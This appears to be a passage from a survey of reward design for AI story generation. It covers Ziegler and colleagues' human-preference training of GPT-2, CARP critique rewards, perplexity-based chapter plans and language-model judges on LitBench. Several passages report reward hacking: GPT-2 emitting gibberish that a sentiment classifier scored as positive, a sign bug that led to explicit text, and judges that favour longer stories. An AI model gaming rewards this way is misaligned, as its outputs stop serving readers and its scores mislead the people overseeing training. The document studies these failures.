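Researchers can now evaluate stories about photographs without a reference story. *VIST-GPT* (2025), for example, measures how closely the nouns in a story match the images. But *Natural Language Generation from Visual Events* (2025) finds that overlap metrics are still common in this field. As rewards for language models, these metrics have largely been replaced by reward models trained on human judgments and by automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. To reward stories, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a language model that compares two versions of a story.

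Recent papers have also returned to adversarial rewards, with much larger models. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a language model to answer like an expert while a critic learns to tell its answers from those of real experts. Both write out their reasoning, and the training doesn't need a program that checks whether answers are correct. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines such a program with a model trained to recognize human answers, which can reward qualities that the program misses. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a separate model of this kind for each audience.

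These rewards can still be hacked. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a reward model that learns too slowly gives noisy scores that the policy can exploit. To counter this, it proposes updating the reward model several times for each policy update, training it on both old and new examples, and limiting the size of the rewards, much as Wang and colleagues did.

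Overlap can also work better as a reward than the 2018 results suggest. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward to train language models to follow instructions. They first checked how often BLEU gave the higher score to the reply that a person preferred. With five reference answers from language models, it did so 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for choosing the longer reply. With a single reference from a very small model, the rate fell to 60.9%.

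They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 instructions, most of them for writing tasks. Its average score on four tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU, to 45.9 with the reward model, and to 40.0 when it was trained to imitate the reference answers. A language model graded these tests, and two people also compared 120 pairs of replies. One person found the BLEU-trained model's reply at least as good as the other reply in 67.5% of pairs, and the second person did in 52.5%. Both were among the paper's authors, but they did not know which model had written which reply.

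Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training methods. The choice of metric may matter too, since models rewarded for BLEU had not produced nonsense in 2018 either. Function words in a meaningless order rarely form the three- and four-word sequences that BLEU counts.

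## Story continuations rewarded by human comparisons

The rewards for plots and photo stories came from formulas or from texts people had already written. A designer can instead show people several new texts, ask which is best and train a reward model to predict their choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where they trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books. After training on 5,000 choices, human judges rated the new model's continuations happier than the original model's 88% of the time. Each continuation was only about a sentence long, so the experiment tested style more than storytelling. Others have since looked for rewards that suit longer stories.

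### Choosing the best of four

The model was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that the researchers had already fine-tuned on a large collection of books. It received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and added 24 more. Workers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one in one task and the most vividly descriptive one in the other. In the first task, they had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

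Ziegler and colleagues had earlier asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed. Choices between continuations were noisy too. Two labellers picked the same happy continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time.

### From choices to a reward

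The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that gives each continuation a single number, r. The model turns the four numbers into probabilities that a person would choose each continuation:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

Training reduces the loss

loss = −log p_b

where b is the continuation that the person chose. Suppose the model gives four continuations the rewards 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the labeller picks the last one:

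| Continuation | Reward | Predicted probability | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| D (chosen) | −1 | 0.07 | +0.93 |

The loss is −log 0.07, or about 2.6. It would have been about 0.6 if the labeller had picked A, so the model changes most when the labeller picks an option to which it gave a low probability.

Adding 5 to all four rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the choices determine only the differences between rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's continuations.

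### Keeping the text readable

They then trained GPT-2 with PPO on two million continuations, using the reward

R = r − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the excerpt, y the continuation, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The second term, a KL penalty, comes from work by Jaques and colleagues.

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty's weight, β, by up to 2% at each update to keep the KL divergence near a target of 10 for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. A divergence of 10 over 24 tokens is about 0.42 per token, so a typical token was about 1.5 times as probable under the trained model as under the original. The labellers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

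They also tried training without a penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. GPT-2 continued every excerpt with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this kind of text a 99.97% probability of being positive. When they added a reward for variety, GPT-2 produced a wider range of gibberish.

### Human choices against a classifier

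The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews to tell praise from complaints. With the KL penalty in place, it produced readable text, so Ziegler and colleagues could compare it with the reward model trained on human choices. Three labellers judged continuations for each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority decided:

| Opponent of the model trained on 5,000 choices | Wins, happy | Wins, descriptive |
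|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-2 trained on the classifier | 77% | Not tested |
| GPT-2 trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-2 trained on 5,000 choices, some collected during RL | 50% | 48% |

Increasing the number of human choices from 5,000 to 20,000 made little difference, though using fewer than 5,000 made the results worse. Collecting new choices as the model changed didn't help either.

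The printed samples suggest why the model trained on the classifier lost. Asked to continue a tense scene between characters called Ailia and Gunnar, it wrote, "I love this. I love this whole room," which reads more like a hotel review than part of the scene. The model trained on human choices had Gunnar smile at Ailia.

Seven of that model's nine printed samples mention somebody smiling, compared with two of nine for the classifier's model and none for the original. Nine samples are too few to establish how often each model does this, but a smile is an easy way to make a single sentence happy. Labellers who see one sentence at a time have no reason to object to it, though someone reading a whole story might.

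The 88% also comes from the same pool of labellers who supplied the training choices, so it shows that the model learned what those labellers pick, which can differ from what the researchers want. In a separate summarization task, labellers preferred summaries copied from the source to human-written ones. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed, and suggests that labellers were saving time by just checking for copied text.

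### A reward with the wrong sign

During the project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, because reversing all of R turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from ordinary English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't print the faulty formula, but their account is consistent with the penalty being reversed twice, which restored its original sign, and r being reversed only once.

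In this invented example, K is the log ratio in the penalty and β is 0.1:

| Continuation | r | K | Intended: r − βK | All reversed: −r + βK | With the bug: −r − βK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 8 | −3.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 200 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

The cheerful continuation scores highest under the intended reward. Gibberish scores highest if everything is reversed, and fluent text that labellers would hate scores highest with the bug.

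The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as the worst, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a training run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt the production line.

### Critiques as a reward

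A supervised model, a reward model trained on comparisons, and RL with a KL penalty together became the standard form of RLHF. OpenAI and other companies used it to make chatbots follow instructions.

A comparison records which text somebody preferred but not why. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a text's problems instead, since two people might disagree about which flaw is worst but agree that both flaws are real. *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of about 1.38 million critiques of this kind, on passages from more than 80,000 stories.

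The reward came from CARP, a model that converts a passage and a critique into separate lists of numbers. It was trained to make the two lists similar when the critique was written for that passage and dissimilar when it was written for another. A user could then describe a quality in words, such as vivid imagery, without anyone first collecting examples of it. The reward was the similarity between that description and a new story.

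Castricato and colleagues used this reward to train a GPT-2 model that had learned from simple five-sentence stories. For some qualities, the model exploited the reward and its writing collapsed, while for others it learned nothing. CARP gave most passages middling scores, which gave PPO little basis for distinguishing good continuations from bad ones.

To get a clearer signal, the researchers used a program to group similar critiques, which produced 91 groups and left out about half of the critiques. They labelled the groups by hand, chose six distinct ones and retrained CARP on 1,000 examples of each to predict which label fitted a passage. For example, two drafts might have similarities of 0.31 and 0.33 to a description of a fight, but probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 for the label "fighting". They trained another version on characters that a language model had classified as good, neutral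 or evil.

Twenty-five people then read 44 short passages each and picked the label that fitted best. The table shows how often they picked the intended one:

| Story generator | Six topics | Three kinds of character |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 steered by a second model (GeDi) | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX, about 20 times larger, given instructions | 48.9% | 46.0% |
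| GPT-2 trained on the original CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 trained on the retrained CARP | 61.5% | 67.5% |

The retrained reward was clearly better at producing the requested quality. Castricato and colleagues describe these results as human preferences, but participants never said which story they liked more, so a passage could be easy to label and still be bad to read. Their sample of imagery has a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness", and "criseness" isn't a word. The reward was higher for passages that resembled those critics had discussed for their imagery, and these evidently included overwrought prose. In early experiments the model also often confused extreme violence with humour.

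CARP learned from short passages and comments on them, so it can't judge how a plot develops over a whole book.

### Making the real next chapter more probable

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, avoided scoring new stories altogether. They used 30 books published in 2024 or later, which gave them 1,004 chapters for training. For each chapter, a language model read an outline of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then measured how much the plan helped it predict the real next chapter:

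improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan)

The reward depended on the size of the improvement:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9. Small improvements compound over every token, so a 1% fall in perplexity makes a 2,000-token chapter about 500 million times as probable.

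The model can't raise this reward by writing longer or more ornate chapters, because the text being predicted is fixed. But a generic plan might raise it. An improvement of 0.05% earns half of the maximum reward, and a plan that only repeats the characters' names and predicts an argument might achieve that for many chapters. The reward also measures only how well a plan helps predict the chapter the author wrote, so a plan for a different but equally good chapter may earn nothing.

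Before training, plans from Qwen2.5-7B made the real chapters slightly less predictable on average, by 0.06%. Gurung and Lapata trained it with GRPO and had the frozen copy write new chapters from its plans. People who worked in creative writing compared these chapters with those from three other versions. The table shows the estimated probability that they would prefer the version trained with RL:

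| Quality | Against no plan | Against an untrained model's plan | Against a model trained to imitate chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% | 84.2% |
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% | 89.5% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% | 89.5% |

The model trained to imitate chapters was a weak opponent because it often repeated itself. The comparison with an untrained model's plan is the best test of RL, but each comparison rests on only 20 judgments. Eleven wins, 6 losses and 3 ties would give the figure of 64.7% if ties were excluded. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. Using a plan may have improved the plot little because the versions with and without one had the same synopsis to follow.

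Length doesn't explain the preferences. Chapters averaged 1,480 words with the trained plans and 1,487 without plans, and their vocabulary was about equally varied. The reward, improvement in perplexity, correlated weakly with people's judgments (0.33 across 60 comparisons). In initial tests, people almost always preferred the real chapters to generated ones.

### Language models as judges

A reward based on a real next chapter needs an existing book, but a language-model judge, like the one in *Rewarding Creativity*, can score any new story. The designer asks it to pick the better of two stories, often with a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as imagery, tension and insight. The judge is useful as a reward only if its choices resemble readers' choices.

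In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this with stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts and vote on them. They made 2,480 test pairs of stories that answered the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. Both stories needed at least 10 votes, and the gap had to be at least 25%. The winner also had to be the more recent story, so that it hadn't won just by having more time to collect votes.

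They compared ready-made judges with models trained on 43,827 other pairs:

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ready-made | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, ready-made | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ready-made | 73% |
| Trained to explain its choice first | 72% |
| Trained to give only a score or a choice | 78% |

Random choice would agree half the time. The score-only version used the two-story form of Ziegler and colleagues' loss. Explanations made the trained judges less accurate, even though explanations often help models solve maths problems.

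Before Fein and colleagues balanced the story pairs for length, voters preferred the longer story 65% of the time. Always choosing the longer story would therefore have matched the votes on those pairs more often than the small ready-made judges did on the balanced ones. When the researchers trained a judge without balancing for length, it chose the longer story in most cases. A story generator rewarded by such a judge could increase its reward by padding its stories.

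According to Fein and colleagues, Feuer and colleagues found in 2025 that style explained the verdicts of language-model judges more often than substance did, though the tests covered tasks such as dialogue and summarization rather than fiction. A rubric that gives points for imagery could make this problem worse by rewarding a story for each extra metaphor, as CARP's imagery label did.

The most relevant test for RL used new machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained judge picked the best and the worst for each prompt. Forty-six people then compared the two, choosing the judge's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

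Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that their judge works on new stories. It shows some agreement between the judge and readers, but the gap is small given that the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two typical ones. RL also pushes a generator towards the stories the judge scores highest, and this result suggests that readers may hardly notice the improvement.

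The judges in this test date from 2025, and researchers are still trying to improve on them. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains language-model judges using human-written critiques, and uses LitBench as one of its tests. It presents every pair in both orders, which matters because judges can favour whichever story comes first.

### Whether story quality can be scored

Fein and colleagues argue that taste in fiction is shared widely enough to learn. They cite a 1982 study in which expert writers largely agreed when ranking poems and prose, and a later one that found very similar reading lists across university writing courses. The 78% agreement with Reddit votes is further evidence, since it would be impossible if votes were random.

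But people vote for social reasons as well as for quality, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Winning stories in LitBench often had a twist or a clever joke, which voters on a short-story forum may reward more than a publisher of novels would. Fein and colleagues also cite a more basic objection from the literary scholar Michele Elam, who argues that generated writing makes meaning "senseless" because it represents realities that never occurred in history. They concede that a judge without human experience can't fully capture what a text is worth to people.

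Readers' disagreements also limit how well any single score can match their preferences. Suppose that in every pair of stories, 70% of readers prefer one and 30% the other. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and two random readers would agree with each other only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Some of the disagreement in the test with new stories may therefore reflect differences in taste that a better judge couldn't remove. A generator trained on the majority's choices would serve the other 30% badly.

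Some parts of storytelling have right answers. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, rewarded a model for correctly saying whether a story contained a plot hole that a program had planted. This is still hard for language models. Qwen2.5-32B was right about 53% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 63%, when guessing would give 50%. A reliable detector could penalize contradictions in generated stories, but it wouldn't identify the stories people enjoy. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from LitBench and found that stories seldom lost because of incoherence or bad grammar. More often they were dry or had too many characters to follow.
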